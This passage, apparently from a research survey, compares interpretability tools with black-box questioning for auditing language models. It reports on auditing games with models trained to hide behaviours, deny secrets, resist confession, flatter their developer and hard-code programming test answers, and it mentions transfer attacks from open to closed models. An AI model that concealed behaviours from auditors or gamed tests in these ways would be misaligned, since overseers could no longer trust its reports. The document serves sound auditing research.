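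The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
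| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. A second tool makes the model write what the user would say next, which can reveal what kind of user appeared in its training. All of these tools need only queries to the model. Another language model, the helper, writes many varied prompts for a tool, runs them and returns all the results.

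The helper improved text completion by 23 points without any change in access. Without the helper, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. The experiment therefore doesn't compare black-box and internal methods at equal effort, since a second model did much of the work for the winning tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also put effort into the internal tools, filtering the raw outputs of SAEs and other tools in several stages because they were too long and noisy for the agent to use.

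Internal tools helped most with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate hardly changed. After the stricter training against confession, internal tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model showed only when discussing specific laws. In a version of the model trained on documents, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With SAE features, the count was 8, because features related to AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. It was 14 with activation oracles, models that answer questions about activations. With two of the black-box tools with helpers, it was 15 each.

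Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No internal tool helped the investigator discover this behavior. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this clue in nearly every audit.

Evidence from the SAE did not always lead the investigator to the behaviour. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, and the SAE surfaced a feature about the format of inputs and outputs in competitive programming. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour because it didn't think of the right hypothesis, which would have been easy to check.

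Honesty steering, which added a direction taken from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, failed in a different way. The steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those false leads. The changed answers were a poor guide to how the model behaved without steering.

### Asking a second model about the activations

Activation oracles did better than most internal tools in AuditBench. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made them by fine-tuning a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its input. If $v$ is an activation from the model under study and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, the oracle continues from

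$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations of very different sizes can be used without adjustment. The investigator then types a question, such as what secret word the model is thinking of. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts or predicting nearby words. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this training took 90 hours on one advanced AI chip.

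The researchers tested the oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model. The "Taboo" models give hints about a word but never say it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. Other models follow a coded instruction without revealing it. On these, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. A third group had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it.

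These margins are over other internal methods. Against the best black-box method, the oracles did as well or better on two of the three tasks and worse on the third. That simple method had the model write the user's next message, starting with words like "The secret is". The oracles' practical advantage is that they needed a single question, while the earlier methods needed up to four hand-tuned steps.

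Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to check. Better training data reduced both problems, but their oracles still made things up frequently. An oracle can also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that, which a person reading the text could do without access to the model's internals. Bauer and colleagues also say that in many settings, someone reading the model's written reasoning would reach the same conclusion as the oracle.

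An oracle's answers are more reliable when it is asked the same question repeatedly and only consistent answers are accepted. On the secret-word task, an oracle given one token's activation was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight samples agreed, the accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. An auditor looking for a few reliable leads might well prefer this method.

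Oracles can also outperform questioning the model directly. When Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, an oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens explained why with an average score of 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when given the full text and the same question. With only the last activation, however, the oracle scored 1.26, so a weak result may reflect how the oracle was used.

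The oracle's training may not be what makes it useful. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations together with the text around each. Given a new activation, an AI agent looked up similar ones and read their texts to work out what they had in common. It then removed that theme from the activation and searched again for the next one. This method beat both activation oracles and SAEs, including at extracting secrets. The result suggests that current trained tools add little to what a search of similar examples provides. It doesn't favour black-box work, because the method still reads the model's internals.

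### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted secret may be unusually easy to detect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested internal tools on odd behaviour that models picked up in ordinary training. In its method, CHIVE, an AI investigator reads a model's replies to many prompts, mostly from real users, and flags anything unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt, samples new replies and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

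When asked to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it made this error in 1 of 30. The original names had led the model to treat "max" as the largest possible result.

Such experiments produce questions with known answers. A second AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers set the right answer to "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between.

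Some agents could also make up to five calls to one internal tool. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and natural-language autoencoders, which are trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier auditing games. Here, none improved on reading the conversation alone, for either model studied. The researchers got the same result with predictors from three companies. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help either.

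The agents did use the tools' output. Sometimes it corrected a mistake, as when a tool revealed that the model had memorised an association, but about as often it misled them or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

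Karvonen and colleagues barred every kind of intervention. This rule makes sense for their test, because an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it had to predict, and one that could patch or steer the activations would come close to doing so. But the null result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. It is not evidence against activation patching, which researchers would normally use to test the link that was missing.

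The test is also limited, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, to behaviours whose causes show up when someone edits the prompt, and anyone who can query the model could find those causes without internal tools. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions like whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour, but nobody has reliable answers to those questions to score the tools against. Failure on the easier questions is still a bad sign for the harder ones, because an auditor would have to trust the tool more there.

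One defence of internal tools is that investigators can use them to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly matched training data. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and guessing a cause that someone has already confirmed is easier than finding it during a real investigation. But these cases show that a correct hypothesis from a tool isn't evidence that the tool helped unless someone checks what the investigator would have suggested without it.

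### How the test models were trained

Planted and natural behaviours may give different results because fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces throughout its activations. A Taboo model has its secret word active even where nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an investigator can look for the concept that doesn't belong. In the `randomNum` example, no concept is out of place, since the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt. The difficulty is in knowing that they caused the error.

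Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects its detection. They trained small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering and two ways of turning activations into likely words.

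The scores still varied greatly between models with the same quirk. No training method consistently made detection easiest across quirks, tools and base models. A quirk introduced during the model's original preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, was usually among the hardest to detect. Introducing a quirk at this stage is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise in practice than adding it to a finished model.

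Distillation made detection harder still. The researchers trained a clean model on replies from a model with the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these student models, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. The students had learned the quirk from fairly ordinary replies rather than artificial training texts, so their activations may have carried fewer odd traces.

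The tools also did better when they could compare the altered model with the original. In practice, auditors often can't make this comparison, because a behaviour that arises gradually in training leaves no clean "before" version.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that hide information. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the car models from Pando. These scored only about 86% as well as the original Gemma on a test of general conversation. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, because it had learned to output a single "yes" or "no", so such a model is a poor test of how well questioning works.

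Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with preference pairs, keeping the same rules, and repeated the audits. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more knowledge and conversational ability. Among 19 of the models with quirks, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that the logit lens scored poorly in Pando partly because the models had lost some knowledge and conversational ability. For most other tools, changes in these measures didn't reliably predict changes in the audit results. Across the 80 original models, however, the measures helped explain the results of six of the nine methods the researchers compared.

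No single correction would work for all the published scores, because the two studies point in different directions. Szablewski and colleagues found cases where more realistic training makes a quirk harder to detect, so a standard benchmark would overstate how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues found that a less damaged model can be easier to read with one tool, so a benchmark full of damaged models would understate how well that tool works.

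Wang and colleagues also built 163 medical models, each with one of three biases: linking rheumatoid arthritis with women, aggressive treatment with young patients, or low doses with Asian patients. An AI auditor could question each model and read its reasoning, and in some audits it also had an internal tool. For the racial bias, honesty steering, SAEs and a tool that translates activations into likely words all helped. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without internal tools, the auditor tended to score higher on models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

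### Whether causal tools do better than reading

One hypothesis that would explain much of this is that tools that estimate what affects the output help more than tools that only read what is present, because a concept can be active without the model using it. The Pando results fit this well. Gradients and relevance patching, which estimate how much each field affects the answer, helped, but the logit lens did not. The CHIVE results also fit, since the tools described the relevant concepts but left out the causal link.

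Other results don't fit this pattern. In Pando, neither circuit tracing, which estimates how features contribute to one another and to the output, nor SAE features ranked by gradient gave a reliable gain. In AuditBench, honesty steering, which intervenes on the model, did worst of all, while activation oracles, which only read activations, were among the best internal tools. A second form of steering, based on prompts that tend to produce confessions, also did well there. In tests on medical biases, honesty steering helped with one bias and hurt with another.

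Part of the conflict comes from using "intervention" for two different methods. Activation patching, which replaces an activation and measures the effect, tests a specific claim about what the output depends on. Steering a model towards honesty and reading what it says is closer to asking it a question, and the answer can be wrong for the same reasons as any other answer from the model. The failure of honesty steering is good evidence against using it as a lie detector, but it is little evidence about activation patching.

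The task also matters. In Pando the investigator knew all ten fields and needed to find out which ones counted, so a score for each field's effect was close to what it needed. In AuditBench the investigator didn't know what to look for. A tool that only shows that the model is representing AI regulation can be very useful there, even without evidence that the concept causes anything, because the investigator can follow it up in conversation. The results therefore better fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which estimates of causal effects help to choose between known candidates and reading can help to find a candidate. The failure of circuit tracing in Pando counts against even this version, unless it failed because GPT-5.1 couldn't make good use of a complicated graph.

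None of these comparisons tested exact activation patching against questioning the model, although patching is arguably the method most likely to reveal a mechanism. A fair test would give one investigator a fixed number of patched runs and another the same number of runs with edited prompts. It would also include some questions that could not be answered by editing prompts, such as which of two signals a model uses when the two agree on every natural input.

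## New architectures and closed models as costs of working inside

Even if an internal tool beat questioning the model in a fair test, it would still have two drawbacks that black-box testing largely avoids. It might stop working when developers adopt a new architecture, and outsiders could use it only on models whose internals they can access.

### Whether a new architecture would waste the work

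Researchers developed most current internal methods on transformers that generate text from left to right. If the most important future systems have a different design, years of work on attention heads may be of little use. This risk depends on how likely a large change in design is and how hard the methods are to adapt.

The likelihood of a large change in architecture can only be estimated, but smaller changes have already happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers. These replace an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Mamba and RWKV replace standard attention with recurrence. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several steps.

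All these designs still pass vectors from layer to layer. They are therefore a good test of how well methods work with the changes developers have made so far, but they provide little evidence about a system that computes in a completely different way.

### Methods that carried over

Mamba reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state. In simplified form,

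$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is what the model reads out of it. The matrices depend on the input, so the model can choose what to keep. If $A_t$ multiplies the state by 0.9 at every step, information from ten tokens ago remains at about 35% of its original strength. A transformer can look back at each earlier token separately, whereas Mamba has only this mixture. But Mamba then adds its result to a residual stream, as a transformer does.

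Several methods needed only that shared feature. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, starting with steering. On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and survival instinct, steering changed Mamba's probability of showing a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours it had almost no effect in either model.

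They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information from earlier tokens passes through the state. Adding a vector to the state worked, but combining it with ordinary steering was only slightly better than ordinary steering alone. They suggest this is because ordinary steering already changes the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, trains a simple linear map for each layer that turns its activations into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. One difference from transformers is that in the earliest layers the lens shows the current word instead of a guess about the next one, which could mislead an unwary user. This happens because the Mamba models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

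For the third, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered truthfully, could still pick out the right answer in the "Bob" prompts.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, asked whether methods for locating facts in transformers also work in Mamba. Using 400 facts, they patched activations between prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and the same prompt about Pelé. The activations that mattered most were at the last token of the name in early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in transformers.

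The parts responsible were different, however. In a transformer of similar size, the MLP layers matter at the name but not at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba that specialises in this way. Mamba has no MLP layers, so to edit facts with ROME they had to try each of three weight matrices in its blocks. All three worked over a range of layers, and the output matrix worked best. Hase and colleagues showed for transformers that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact, so this result mostly shows that ROME also works on Mamba.

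Sharma and colleagues speculate that such different models recall facts in similar places because they read text in order. The end of a name is the first point at which a model can recognise whom the text is about. If this is right, some findings, as well as the methods, will carry over to any model that reads from left to right. The comparison covered only one model of each kind, so this is still a guess.

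### Methods that needed redesign

Patching also works on mixture-of-experts models, but the results are harder to interpret and much harder to estimate with gradients. Suppose a router gives expert A a score of 2.0 and expert B 1.9, and the model uses only the higher-scoring expert. Expert A would add 0.5 to the logit difference, and B would subtract 0.3. If a patch in an earlier layer lowers A's score by 0.2 and changes nothing else, the model switches to B and the logit difference falls by 0.8.

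The gradient in the original run is zero, because a small enough change in the scores doesn't switch the expert. Dividing the change into steps doesn't help, since the gradient is zero at every step and the whole drop happens between two steps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this problem in two recent models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced experts in up to three layers and tried to predict the effect on the model's preference between two answers. Their baseline was the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching. When they stopped later layers from switching experts, the baseline's average error on Qwen3.6 fell from 0.055 to 0.0002, although the effects stayed about 91% as large. Using 20 steps instead of five barely reduced the error. These results are strong evidence that the switches caused nearly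 all of the error.

Their new method records what the unselected experts would have contributed and estimates which of them later layers will switch to. It reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and 22–47% on Gemma4, depending on the set of questions. It also found more of the five most influential combinations of experts (79% instead of 63% on Qwen3.6). But making the changes and running the model is still the better choice for studying these models, because it gives exact results and currently takes less computation than the new method.

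Applying SAEs to diffusion language models required two new design choices: which positions to train on and how to steer. A transformer that writes from left to right gives one activation per token at each layer, but a diffusion model processes the same text many times with different parts masked. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried training on masked positions and on unmasked ones. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction at every step of filling in the text, either at all positions or only at those still masked.

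With these changes the method worked on two models, Dream and LLaDA. Steering them usually scored higher than steering comparable left-to-right models, on a measure that combines how strongly the concept appears with how fluent the text is. The advantage was greatest in the deepest layers. Dream may have scored higher because each position received the vector 30 times, once per step, so the comparison doesn't show that its features are better. Replacing Dream's early activations with the SAE's reconstruction also sometimes improved its predictions, whereas this normally makes a language model worse.

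### Methods that failed

The clearest failure was the experiment in which Geva and colleagues stopped one token from attending to another. In the simplified formula for Mamba, one can calculate what token $k$ contributes to the output at a later position $q$:

$$C_q A_q A_{q-1} \cdots A_{k+1} B_k x_k$$

This works much like an attention weight multiplied by a value, but there is no clean way to subtract token $k$'s contribution from one later position. Before this step, Mamba blends each token with its neighbours and applies a non-linear function, so the vector $x_k$ no longer depends on token $k$ alone.

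Sharma and colleagues could only cut a token off from all later positions at once, by replacing its input to this step with an average. Their results suggested that Mamba, like a transformer, passes on information about the relation first and about the subject again later. But they couldn't tell whether the last position gets the subject information directly or through the words in between, which blocking a single connection can show in a transformer.

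Attention maps are similarly limited in hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, because even a perfect account of the attention layers would leave out whatever passes through the recurrent ones. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies how these models retrieve information from their text.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate by design, but *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that they do not divide neatly by topic. If one expert handled law and another handled cooking, an auditor could see which topics were involved by looking at the router's choices. But when two models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deep layers, unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts.

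In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features instead of one broad subject. They described each expert by the SAE features that best predict when the router will choose it. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions identified an expert's tokens about 65% more accurately than descriptions based on token statistics. SAEs, which can be used across architectures, thus did better than treating the architecture's own parts as units of meaning.

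In these results, methods that need only a vector at each layer generally transferred to new architectures with little change, while methods that rely on attention heads did not. Wasted work is therefore much less of a concern for steering, probes and SAEs than for attention maps.

### The same method can give different findings

A researcher who applies a portable method to a new model may find a different mechanism there. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) shows that even a modest change to attention can lead to this. It compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, where every head computes its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share them to save memory. On all three tasks, the circuit relied on one or two heads in the grouped-query models and on tens to hundreds in the standard ones.

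This is encouraging for people who study large models, since it suggests that circuits need not become more spread out as models grow. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and in other design details. Showing that grouping is the cause would require training two models that differ only in grouping.

### Matching the explainer to the model

The choice of explanation method can also matter more than the differences between models. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four kinds of network to recognise patterns of defects on silicon wafers. They paired each network with the internal explanation method that seemed to suit it best. To test an explanation, they deleted pixels in the order it ranked them and averaged the network's confidence over the deletions. A low average means the top-ranked pixels mattered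 to the network's prediction.

A vision transformer explained by attention rollout scored 0.211. The other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activation maps in a late layer. One of these, Swin, is also a transformer, but it limits attention to small windows and keeps its activations in a grid laid out like the image. Swin has no classification token to collect information from the whole image, so rollout can't be applied to it in the usual way. Jia and colleagues conclude that the way a network reads out its answer, rather than whether it is called a transformer, determines which explainer fits.

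They then tried RISE, a black-box method that covers random parts of the picture, here 4,000 times, and records the model's confidence. It scored about 0.1 on all four networks, better than every internal method. So internal methods that fit the architecture well did better than other internal methods, but not better than a black-box method with many queries.

The test probably favours RISE, because both work by blanking out pixels. The ranking of the network families also reversed when the researchers blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero. A firm that compares suppliers' models should therefore be wary of using a different explainer for each, because it won't know whether differences in the heat maps come from the models, the explainers or the testing method.

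### The case for giving auditors access

The second drawback of internal methods is that most people can't use them on the models they most want to check. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need more than queries, partly because an auditor with gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push a model towards a harmful answer. An auditor without them has to estimate this from many queries or guess. Gradient-based attacks also find strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think to try.

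Other reasons concern what a model could do after a small change. Developers train models not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but further training on a few examples can undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out how easily that happens, which matters if the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune the model.

They also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. This is a good reason to vary the tests, but internal access doesn't fully solve the problem. A dishonest developer could also alter the internals, as Rao and colleagues did with their rewritten image classifier.

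Their argument for interpretability is weaker. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. They correctly argue that finding nothing in the activations that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just told it, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses this information to flatter people, and conversations may be the easiest way to do that. Results from auditing games also give only mixed support for tools that read activations. The case for access is therefore stronger for gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning than for current interpretability tools.

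Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, go further and compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They say it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is an unfair description of good black-box tests, which observe what a model does under pressure instead of relying only on what it says about itself. Tlaie and Farrell argue more convincingly that the same model may behave differently in each product built on it, and that a tester can't try every product.

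### Why developers object

Developers have two main reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals. An audit could expose trade secrets, and a leaked model could help criminals or hostile governments. Tlaie and Farrell list theft, tampering and the copying of data among the risks of remote evaluation, and count states among the likely attackers. Some companies also deny that auditors need to look inside. Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

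Keeping the weights on the developer's computers doesn't remove the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal readings could allow an auditor to reconstruct them. Suppose part of a model multiplies an activation of 4,096 numbers by a weight matrix $W$. An auditor records the activations before and after this step for 4,096 tokens and arranges them as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Since $Y = WX$,

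$$W = Y X^{-1},$$

provided that $X$ can be inverted. A text of a few thousand words could thus be enough to recover the matrix, apart from rounding errors. An interface that returned every activation would come close to handing over the model. One that returned only a probe's score, or the change in a logit after a patch, would reveal much less.

### Access without handing over the weights

Several arrangements fall between queries and full access. Casper and colleagues describe three that keep the model on the developer's premises:

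- A research interface lets auditors run internal experiments remotely without copying the weights.
- Auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on these, and submit the finished tests to run on the real model.
- Auditors work on site in a secure room, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities.

Legal measures can add to these protections. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make an auditor no riskier than an employee, and employees may be the greater risk because rival companies regularly recruit them. The researchers also suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer thinks a request would reveal too much.

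The mock model suits experiments that the auditor can plan in full, such as measuring how much a given patch changes the answers to 1,000 prompts. It is much less suited to exploration. The researchers who found the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small worked backwards from the output, and each result determined what they tried next. If every step had needed approval, the work could have taken far longer. Features and steering vectors from the mock model wouldn't work in the real one, so the submitted program would have to find new ones by itself.

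On-site work avoids these problems. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer it in principle but think it isn't feasible yet, so they concentrate on making remote evaluation secure. Their proposals include hardware that protects data during computation, noise added to results to hide individual details, and legal agreements. They respond to the objection that the necessary institutions don't exist yet by saying that regulators could start with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, because early habits are hard to change later.

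Tlaie and Farrell also cite a precedent in European law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms with access to source code and all relevant data. They were writing in March 2025, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, so they argue for deeper access without knowing the code's final terms.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

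An outsider without access to a closed model's internals can study an open model as a surrogate and hope that the closed one works in the same way. Surrogates already work for attacks. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based search on open models and trying the results on the closed ones. The attacker doesn't need the models to be alike inside, since a few queries show whether the attack works.

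Explanations are harder to check. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well they transfer between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question $x$ they calculated the model's log-odds,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the log-odds are 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so the sentence's attribution is 1.8. This method requires only the probabilities of the two answers, which some closed models provide. The Claude and GPT-5 models do not, so the study left them out.

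They compared models using $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. The medians over all pairs of models were:

| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
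| Correct answer is "no", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the top row, models appear to agree on answers more than on reasons, but any two competent models will have highly correlated answers because both give high scores to most questions whose answer is "yes" and low scores to the rest. Within one type of question, the first column shows whether the models are more confident about the same questions. Most of the gap between answers and reasons then disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. So it would be wrong to conclude that models generally reach the same answers for different reasons.

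The values in the second column are still low enough to matter. Repeating the measurement on the same model gave agreement of at least 0.913, so noise explains only a small part of the disagreement. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on reasons fell to 0.168. An explanation taken from one model will often be wrong about another, especially in its details.

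By contrast, the open models attended to the same parts of the text, with a median agreement of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model did so, although its answers differed greatly from the others'. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, so similar attention maps are not evidence that two models use a text in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access–validity inversion, because attention, which requires internal access, was stable but uninformative, while deleting sentences measured the effect directly and required only queries.

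The activations just before the output help to explain this. When the researchers deleted a sentence, these activations changed by similar amounts across the open models (0.843), but the changes were not similarly aligned with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" (0.201). The models reacted strongly to the same deletions, but the effects on their answers differed.

A surrogate does better on some questions than on others, and its own behavior can help identify which ones. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. In the top third, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its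 answer did not predict when its explanation would transfer.

An auditor rarely needs a surrogate for this kind of explanation, though, because anyone who can query GPT-4o and see its probabilities can delete the sentences and measure the effect directly. A surrogate would be more valuable for learning about internal mechanisms, but Chlenski and colleagues didn't test whether the results of activation patching, steering or SAEs transfer.

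Findings from an open model may not transfer reliably to a closed one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a mechanism missing from a readable proxy may still exist in the original model, even though researchers build such proxies to imitate it. There is even less reason to expect an independently trained open model to share the closed model's mechanisms. An auditor who finds no circuit for deception in Llama can't conclude that GPT-4o has none. Finding one may suggest questions to put to GPT-4o, but the answers will be evidence about GPT-4o's behaviour, not about whether it contains the same circuit.
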